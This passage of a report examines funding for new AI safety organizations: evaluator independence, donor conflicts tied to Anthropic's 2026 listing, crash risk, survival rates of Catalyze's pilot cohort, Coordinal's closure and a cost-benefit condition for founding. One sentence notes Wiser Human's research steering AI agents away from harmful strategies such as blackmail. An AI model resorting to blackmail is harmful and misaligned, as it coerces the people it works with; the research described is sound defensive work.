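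The right to publish matters as much as payment. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of evaluator. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. METR, the only evaluator at the top level so far, can also publish its assessments, although Anthropic may ask it to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data. METR can then say publicly whether it thought a removal was justified. A new evaluator would probably start at the lowest level, where Anthropic can block its report.

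An evaluator's donors can also have a stake in the result. In September 2026, the writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR had a conflict of interest because Moskovitz's Anthropic shares helped fund the foundations that support it. Protos reported the claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* without verifying it. Moskovitz replied that all the shares were in his foundation and brought him no personal benefit, and Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving said the shares hadn't gone to Coefficient.

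These replies deal with personal enrichment, but a foundation with Anthropic shares still has more to give away when the price rises, so it could lose money if METR published a damning report on the company. We have no evidence that this has influenced METR, and only a very cynical donor would fund an evaluator to protect a share price. But a charity that wants the public to trust its verdicts would be better off with some large donors who own no AI shares.

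Such donors are becoming harder to find. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, noted in early 2026 that the company's employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofits that might review it. METR refuses such donations, and can afford to because it announced $71 million in new commitments over about six months. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. A new evaluator with three staff and no well-known results would find these donations much harder to refuse.

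An employee could instead give to a pooled fund whose managers choose the grants. This would stop the employee from rewarding or punishing an evaluator directly, but the fund would still grow and shrink with the share price.

### The Anthropic listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold them at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At that price the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares it may still have to issue, for example to staff. The shares opened at $111.50. Five days later they had fallen below the listing price, according to *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* on the Swedish business site Dagens PS.

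All seven Anthropic co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares or wealth. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* valued these pledges at $112 billion at the offer price. Transformer had estimated them at $37.8 billion in early 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. The founders can withdraw their pledges.

Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, and it matches employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own. It has about 5,300 employees, and more than 60 current and former employees have pledged at least 10% of their income to charity through Giving What We Can.

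Little of this will reach a new group soon. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares from the first day, but most existing holders may have to keep the rest for up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027. The co-founders and other large holders may have to wait a year. But Anthropic arranged for employees to sell up to $6 billion in shares in February 2026, so some already have money to give.

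Longer-term estimates are huge and uncertain. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe calculated that the leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving, and Berger expected roughly $40 billion, provided that both Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Only Anthropic has done so. Both figures cover all causes, including global health and animal welfare. If 5% went to AI safety, that would be about $2 billion a year, double what Coefficient expected to spend on AI in 2026.

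More money won't necessarily help small groups, because somebody still has to find them, and new donors with full-time jobs have even less time for this than grantmakers do. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, has met a couple of Anthropic employees but thinks relationships with their philanthropic advisers may matter more. Advisers tend to know the established organizations, but an employee who knows a new founder personally may be willing to make the first donation without a committee.

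Donors' sympathies will also affect which organizations get funded. Transformer cited an Effective Altruism Forum commenter's prediction that donors from the AI industry would disproportionately fund charities aligned with their own interests, and said groups such as PauseAI were unlikely to receive much. Such a pattern would strengthen Leicht's complaint that too many safety organizations share one strategy.

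### If AI valuations fall

Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, wrote *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) for an AI safety strategy meeting in October 2026 and published it on 26 November with comments from about five people. The first question was how likely a crash is, such as an 80% fall in the leading AI companies' value or revenue within two years. One commenter had asked Claude, which estimated 10%, and said their own guess would be higher, if anything. These estimates are impressions, but a 10% chance is high enough to worry a founder who is signing a three-year lease.

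Chen also asked how much of the field's funding depends on AI. Employees' gifts and the OpenAI Foundation's money obviously do. He suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were also heavily exposed to AI, which would extend the risk to SFF, Lightcone Commons and Coefficient. Stan made a similar point in September, arguing that independent scrutiny of AI companies had come to depend on what those companies were worth.

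The usual advice to find several donors helps less when their fortunes all depend on AI shares. Suppose a group has three donors, each with a 10% chance of stopping within two years. If their reasons for stopping are unrelated, the chance of losing all three is 0.1%. If all three would stop only because AI shares had crashed, it is 10%. The group would be safer if one of the three had made their fortune in an unrelated industry, such as supermarkets.

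Investors were already nervous about a bubble when Anthropic listed, as Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) noted. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, but had committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, mostly for computing. Only $69.8 billion of that is due within a year, but Anthropic will need much more revenue or new investment to pay for the rest.

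A moderate fall in share prices can ruin an investor who has borrowed. Newcomer's *The Abrupt Fall of Situational Awareness Is a Warning Sign* reports that Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had bet on AI with borrowed money, had to sell its publicly traded shares in summer 2026 after core holdings fell by around 30%. A foundation that held the same shares without debt would lose around 30% of their value but could keep paying its current grantees, although it might cancel plans to fund new ones.

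Even an 80% fall from the offer price would leave the Anthropic founders' pledge worth about $22 billion on paper, more than twice what Coefficient has directed to all causes since 2014. The more immediate danger is that donors could suddenly pause giving until prices recovered, and groups that had hired in expectation of new gifts could run out of money. A new team with six months of runway would have very little protection compared with established groups that have multi-year grants.

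Unlike FTX's collapse, a crash wouldn't put past donations at risk, but groups couldn't count on the next instalment. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a project at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that nobody would claw back donations of legitimately earned shares just because the industry had failed.

One of Chen's commenters wondered whether a crash would matter so much, since money for AI safety might be worth less if AI had stalled. That could be true for the field as a whole if slower progress gave researchers more time, but it depends on the cause of the crash. In Chen's example, a government shuts down Anthropic in favour of another company's AI, so the donations stop but the danger might continue.

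Donors can reduce the risk more easily than founders can. A donor who intends to support a group for three years could sell enough shares now to cover all three, though they would give up any later gains on those shares.

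## How many new organizations survive and what failure costs

Nobody seems to have published a survival rate for AI safety organizations. There are directories of active groups, profiles of successful founders and a few accounts of closures, but apparently no study that follows everyone who founded an organization in a given year. Funders therefore have little evidence for deciding how much risk to take on a new team.

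### How to measure survival

To measure a survival rate, someone has to list every organization as it starts during a given period, then check whether each one still exists after one, two and five years. If they compile the list later, they will miss many early failures, because a three-person group that closes after eight months may leave behind only an expired website.

Measuring survival also requires a rule for when an organization begins. Before co-founding Coordinal Research, Ronak Mehta worked with someone else in Catalyze's pilot, and the two separated in January 2025. Catalyze's list of eleven organizations leaves out that attempt. Counting every pair from its first day of full-time work would include it and give a lower survival rate.

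An organization can also disappear without failing. Timaeus gave up its independence in 2026, but its researchers joined the much richer Resolution, so counting the merger as a closure would be misleading. Acquisitions are harder to classify, because a buyer may continue the safety work or only want the staff. A team can also keep its name but switch to work unrelated to AI safety. A useful count would report closures, mergers, acquisitions and changes of work separately.

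Lists of active organizations make survival look better than it is. Suppose 20 organizations start each year and a quarter of those still operating close each year. After five years, 100 have started and about 46 remain, including only about five of the first 20. A directory of active organizations compiled then would omit the roughly 54 that had closed.

McAleese's list can't give a survival rate because it includes 15 technical groups founded in 2024 and still active in September 2025, but not the number that started. The rate would be 75% if 20 started and 38% if 40 did. MATS's 10% figure for alumni who co-founded active start-ups also leaves out those that closed. Directories can also contain organizations that are no longer active, like the Chinese policy association that turned out to have no staff.

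Organizations less than two years old can still help estimate two-year survival. Suppose someone follows 20 organizations for their first year, and four close. Ten of the 16 survivors are old enough to follow for a second year, and three of those close. The estimated two-year survival rate is 80% × 70%, or 56%. This method counts the younger organizations in the first-year rate and leaves them out of the second-year rate.

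### The eleven organizations from Catalyze's pilot

Catalyze Impact's winter 2024/25 cohort is one of the few that an outsider can follow, because soon after the programme Catalyze named ten of the eleven organizations and the founder of the other. The table is an original count based on public evidence from 2025 and 2026, and it covers seven of the eleven.

| Organization | Latest sign found | Status |
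|---|---|---|
| Luthien | Its founder gave a talk about its software in 2026 | Apparently active |
| Wiser Human | Finished a project and announced further work | Apparently active |
| Netholabs | Directory entry and a co-founder's website | Apparently active |
| Lyra Research | Became part of Coordinal, which stopped work in 2026 | Merged, then dormant |
| Unnamed company | Became part of Coordinal | Merged, then dormant |
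| AI Leadership Collective | A co-founder was running a different project in 2025 | Probably moved to other work |
| TamperSec | Hiring notice, apparently from early 2025 | Unknown |
| More Light | None | Not checked |
| Live Theory | None | Not checked |
| Anchor Research | None | Not checked |
| Aintelope | None | Not checked |

Luthien is the most clearly active. Its founder, Jai Dhyani, presented its control software to participants in a 2026 hackathon, according to Apart Research's *HackTalk*. Catalyze had introduced him as the only founder, but CoMotion's *Luthien*, a page from the University of Washington's innovation centre, also lists Scott Wofford as a co-founder. Dhyani told Catalyze that, within three months of finishing the programme, he had enough money to operate for more than a year.

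Wiser Human tested ways to steer AI agents away from harmful strategies, such as blackmail, and towards reporting a problem to a human, according to its *Expression of Interest*. In a later project update, the group reported that it had published a paper and its code, spent the project's whole budget on computing for 60,000 tests, and intended to continue. The paper dates from October 2025, so the group lasted at least nine months.

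The evidence for Netholabs is weaker. Christian Larsen, one of its founders, writes on his undated personal website that he spends most of his time at Netholabs. In its directory entry, Netholabs calls itself a neuroscience start-up whose ultimate goal is human mind uploading, and it doesn't mention AI safety. It therefore might not belong in a count limited to AI safety organizations.

Lyra and the unnamed company merged to form Coordinal Research, which became dormant in spring 2026. The unnamed company is almost certainly Vectis AI, which Coordinal mentioned in its funding appeal.

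The AI Leadership Collective planned fellowships to help employees of leading AI companies introduce safety measures there. In its closing report, Catalyze Impact quotes Cecilia Callas, one of the collective's founders, as saying she had raised seed money for an AI safety communications project instead. She was still working with her co-founder, so the team may have stayed together after apparently dropping its first plan.

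The latest sign of activity at TamperSec is a hiring post by jonathan h for two engineers and someone to develop the business. A hardware company can work for a year without announcing anything, so the lack of later news isn't good evidence that it closed.

Three of the eleven organizations (27%) therefore appear to be active. If TamperSec and the four unchecked organizations have all survived too, the number is eight (73%). Counting Callas's new project as a survivor would raise these figures to 36% and 82%. Even the three apparent survivors could have closed since they last showed activity, because none of the evidence comes from autumn 2026.

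### How little a cohort of eleven can prove

Checking all eleven organizations would remove the unknowns, but the sample would still be very small. If, for example, seven had survived, the observed survival rate would be 64%, but another eleven organizations from the same kind of programme might have done better or worse by luck.

The Wilson interval is a standard way to express that uncertainty. For an observed share *r* among *n* organizations, its limits are

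(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *r* = 7/11 and *n* = 11, the interval runs from about 35% to 85%. A funder who expected six in ten new teams to fail and one who expected most to succeed could both find support in that result.

Narrowing the interval to about ten percentage points either way would take data from roughly 90 organizations, or four to five years of founding if the field gains 20 a year. The real uncertainty is probably larger than the formula gives, because it treats the organizations as independent, and Catalyze's eleven had the same training and looked for money in the same months.

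The result may not apply equally to other teams, because Catalyze chose these founders from more than 200 applicants and introduced them to donors. Founders it rejected may have done worse, and a cohort recruited through Project Tailwind would start with far more money.

### Why Coordinal stopped

Coordinal is the cohort's best-documented failure. Its founders wanted to build a system that could carry out AI safety experiments with little human help. A researcher would describe a study to repeat, and the system would write the code, run the experiment and return a report.

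Mehta had a doctorate in machine learning and had worked for a year at a start-up building on language models, according to his and Thibodeau's funding pitch (Mehta and Thibodeau). He attended MATS, left an engineering job in autumn 2024 and joined Catalyze. In early 2025, he and Thibodeau spent much of their time applying to four funders, none of which gave them a grant. A donor who had turned them down then reconsidered, and they raised $125,000 as an investment. That sum probably includes the $110,000 that Catalyze reported.

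More than half of the money went to computing and contractors. The rest would have covered two San Francisco Bay Area salaries for at most six months. Mehta was also spending about $5,000 a month of his own savings, so waiting six months for one funder's answer cost him about $30,000.

Mehta and his co-founder Thibodeau separated in October 2025. Another co-founder joined in November and left in late January 2026. Mehta thinks both separations were right and should have come sooner. He doesn't explain what caused them, which is considerate to his former partners but makes it hard for other founders to learn from what happened.

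Early in 2026, Mehta made a last attempt to show that the system worked. He ran it on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, where a score of 1 matches METR's reference solution. Over a month, using about $30,000 of computing, the system's average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624. But a friend who tried the version meant for users couldn't work out how to use it. By then Mehta was exhausted, and he decided to stop unless somebody funded the work.

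Coefficient Giving had been talking to him since December. It was interested in a team to automate the replication of published research, and he proposed a one-year budget of $1 million. In April it declined, citing too little research experience.

Mehta blames slow funding decisions and his attempt to work as a manager, a researcher and a cloud engineer at once. He also says he kept adding features and rarely showed the result to anyone, while AI companies released tools, such as Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, that replaced parts of what he had built. A table of closures could list Coordinal under money, co-founders, agenda or hiring, but any one of these categories alone would be misleading.

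Mehta also came to believe a small grant can do more harm than good when it supports a founder without funding the work. Timaeus is a counterexample. Its first $143,000 was close to Coordinal's $125,000, but it won $455,000 more within months. A small first grant seems most useful when the team can produce something that persuades the next funder before the money runs out. Mehta thinks he should have produced his RE-Bench results six to ten months earlier.

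Catalyze's early measures couldn't have detected any of this. Catalyze had presented Coordinal as one of three promising organizations from the pilot. It aimed for co-founder partnerships to last four months after the programme, and Mehta and Thibodeau's lasted about eight.

### Other closures

Some organizations close for reasons that have little to do with their work. The Future Fund launched in February 2022 and ended that November, when FTX collapsed. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied AI risk, closed in April 2024. Its host faculty had stopped it from raising money and hiring in 2020. Its closure shows that a host institution can close a group that still has willing donors, but it is weak evidence of how long new groups last, because the institute was nearly two decades old.

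Public accounts like these are a poor sample of all closures. People write about well-known institutions when they close, and someone with a thoughtful explanation may publish it. Founders who hope for another grant have less reason to describe a bad hire or a dispute over money, and funders seldom publish their side. For example, Mehta is the only source for Coefficient's stated reason for turning him down.

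### Businesses, charities and start-ups

Other fields have followed many more new organizations, but they differ from AI safety in ways that affect survival.

| Comparison | Approximate record | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| New US business establishments | 80% survive one year, just under 70% two years, and half five years | The count starts when an establishment has paid employees |
| Charities from Charity Entrepreneurship | One in five closed or achieved little | The programme researches the idea before it looks for founders |
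| US technology companies with seed funding | Fewer than half raised a second round | A company can survive without raising more |

The business figures come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which tracks workplaces through payroll records. The figures would leave out two founders who worked on a small grant without a payroll and gave up after four months. Many businesses can earn money from their first day, while a research group may depend on two or three donors. Both differences suggest that AI safety groups would survive at a lower rate if counted from their first day.

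Charity Entrepreneurship is closer in purpose, but its charities often run programs that others have already tested, such as vaccination reminders, and donors can check how many people those programs reached. The one-in-five figure is Charity Entrepreneurship's own assessment from earlier years, and it counts both charities that closed and charities that continued but had little effect.

The start-up figures come from the research firm CB Insights, which followed more than a thousand companies that first raised seed money between 2008 and 2010. About two thirds either closed or became self-supporting, but the firm couldn't tell which. A safety company that supported itself after one investment would be a success for its founders, but would look the same in these data as one that had closed.

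If AI safety organizations survived at the same rate as US businesses, seven or eight of Catalyze's eleven would remain after two years. The count above puts the number of survivors between three and eight, so their survival rate could be similar or much lower.

### When failure costs little

Hobbhahn argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that even if more than half of new organizations failed, the opportunity cost of funding them could be minimal, because many of their staff would otherwise be unable to contribute and some might join teams making AI more capable. If an organization closed, its staff could probably find jobs at another one and use what they had learned. He also responded to the objection that new organizations would keep talented people away from the leading AI companies, arguing that those companies offered more money, status, computing power and mentorship and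 could probably hire anyone they really wanted.

The cases only partly support him. Callas moved to another safety project, and Thomas Larsen became a researcher after leaving the Center for AI Policy. METR turned Mehta down after a work trial, though he was skilled enough to earn a living afterward through contract work on tools for automating research.

Hobbhahn's argument also says much more about the founders' time than about the grant. A simple condition includes both. Founding is worthwhile if

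*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *C* + *K*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *S* is the value of a success, *F* is the value of a failure, *C* is the value of what the team would otherwise have done, and *K* is what the money and supervision would have achieved elsewhere. *F* may be above zero, because a failed group can leave useful results, or below zero if it does harm. Rearranging gives the lowest acceptable chance of success:

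*p* > (*C* + *K* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

The team of three with a $400,000 grant for about a year can serve as an example. One unit is the value of a year's work by a good researcher at an established organization. A research post at a large organization cost $185,000 in the earlier budget, so the grant would pay for two such researchers there, with a little left for supervision, and *K* is 2. The other numbers are invented. Success is worth 12 units over several years, after subtracting later grants and what others would have done anyway, and failure is worth half a unit.

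| | No other safety post | Strong offers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, *p* | 25% | 25% |
| Expected value of founding | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Team's other work, *C* | 0.3 | 3 |
| Money and supervision elsewhere, *K* | 2 | 2 |
| *C* + *K* | 2.3 | 5 |
| Gain or loss from founding | +1.1 | −1.6 |
| Lowest acceptable *p* | 16% | 39% |

Suppose two teams are equally likely to succeed if they found an organization. The first team would otherwise do a little independent research, so the field loses almost none of their work if they found one. Only that team should go ahead, because the members of the second would otherwise fill three good jobs.

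But the two teams probably don't have the same chance. If the first team has a 10% chance, founding is worth 1.65 units, less than the 2.3 the team gives up, so it shouldn't go ahead. If the second has a 45% chance, founding is worth 5.7 units, more than the 5 it gives up. So Hobbhahn can be right that rejected applicants give up less, and Coefficient Giving can still be right to look for founders who have other offers.

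The thresholds move a great deal when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | No other safety post | Strong offers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 39% |
| Success is worth 5 units | 40% | Never worthwhile |
| Failure does harm worth 2 units | 31% | 50% |
| Money and supervision would achieve only 0.5 elsewhere | 3% | 26% |
| Employers have runners-up who are nearly as good (*C* = 0.5) | Unchanged | 17% |

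The value of success matters most, but nobody knows what that value is. Mehta's experience is a reason to use a low figure for tools that AI companies are likely to build themselves. Coordinal could have survived for years and still added little if Anthropic released a similar tool a few months later. An independent evaluator is harder for an AI company to replace, so a successful one could be worth more.

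Money is less scarce than it was in 2023, but grantmakers are still short of time, so losing $400,000 on a failed organization is less serious than it was, while wasting a month of a grantmaker's time is more serious. Supervision is also still scarce, and a senior researcher who advises a failing team for a year could have supervised someone else.

The chance of success in the formula differs from the survival rate, because nonprofits can survive on loyal donors without achieving much, and Timaeus succeeded well enough to merge. The condition also doesn't cover when founders should stop. If a team with strong job offers closes after six months instead of a year, it gives up about half as much other work and money. Hobbhahn's proposed trial period therefore makes most sense for people who could get their old jobs back.

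### Costs and benefits outside the formula

The condition is about the loss to the field, which can differ greatly from the founder's own loss. Mehta estimated that the three jobs he was doing would together have cost close to $1 million a year at industry rates. If he would otherwise have done engineering unrelated to safety, the field lost almost nothing when he left that work, though he gave up a lot of pay. Founders who have families to support or need a visa may be unable to take the risk of leaving a paid job.

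The field can also lose more than the year of the grant, because someone who burns out may leave AI safety altogether or take a job they would once have thought too easy. Mehta still wants to work on the problem but has become doubtful about starting organizations under current funding conditions. A potential founder who hears such doubts from several people may never try.

A failure can damage other groups too. Funders who have a bad experience may become more cautious with the next inexperienced team. Hobbhahn suspected this had happened after earlier grants. Some organizations also protect people who rely on them, so their failure could do harm that a failed interpretability project would not. More Light told Catalyze that it was protecting someone in conflict with an AI company, along with witnesses who had faced intimidation. If a group like that ran out of money, those people could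 lose their lawyers and security advice when they most needed them.

Skills are the most certain benefit. Mehta learned to deploy a complicated system, run a company's payroll and end partnerships without destroying the relationships. He could use all of these skills at another organization, and he learned much of this through work he considers unsuccessful. But he might have learned some of it faster in an established group, with an experienced engineer to correct him.

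Results that others can use also reduce what is lost when an organization fails. A team that publishes small results every few months leaves more behind than one that saves everything for a large launch. Wiser Human's paper and code would remain available if the group closed tomorrow. Much of what Coordinal built is harder to reuse, because it is software designed around one unfinished product, and newer models already match its RE-Bench scores.

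A funder could also pay for an orderly shutdown. For the team of three, two months of expenses would come to $59,000, enough for the founders to look for work, hand over their code and write down what went wrong. But that is about 15% of the grant, and a team close to its first good result would rather spend the money on two more months of research.
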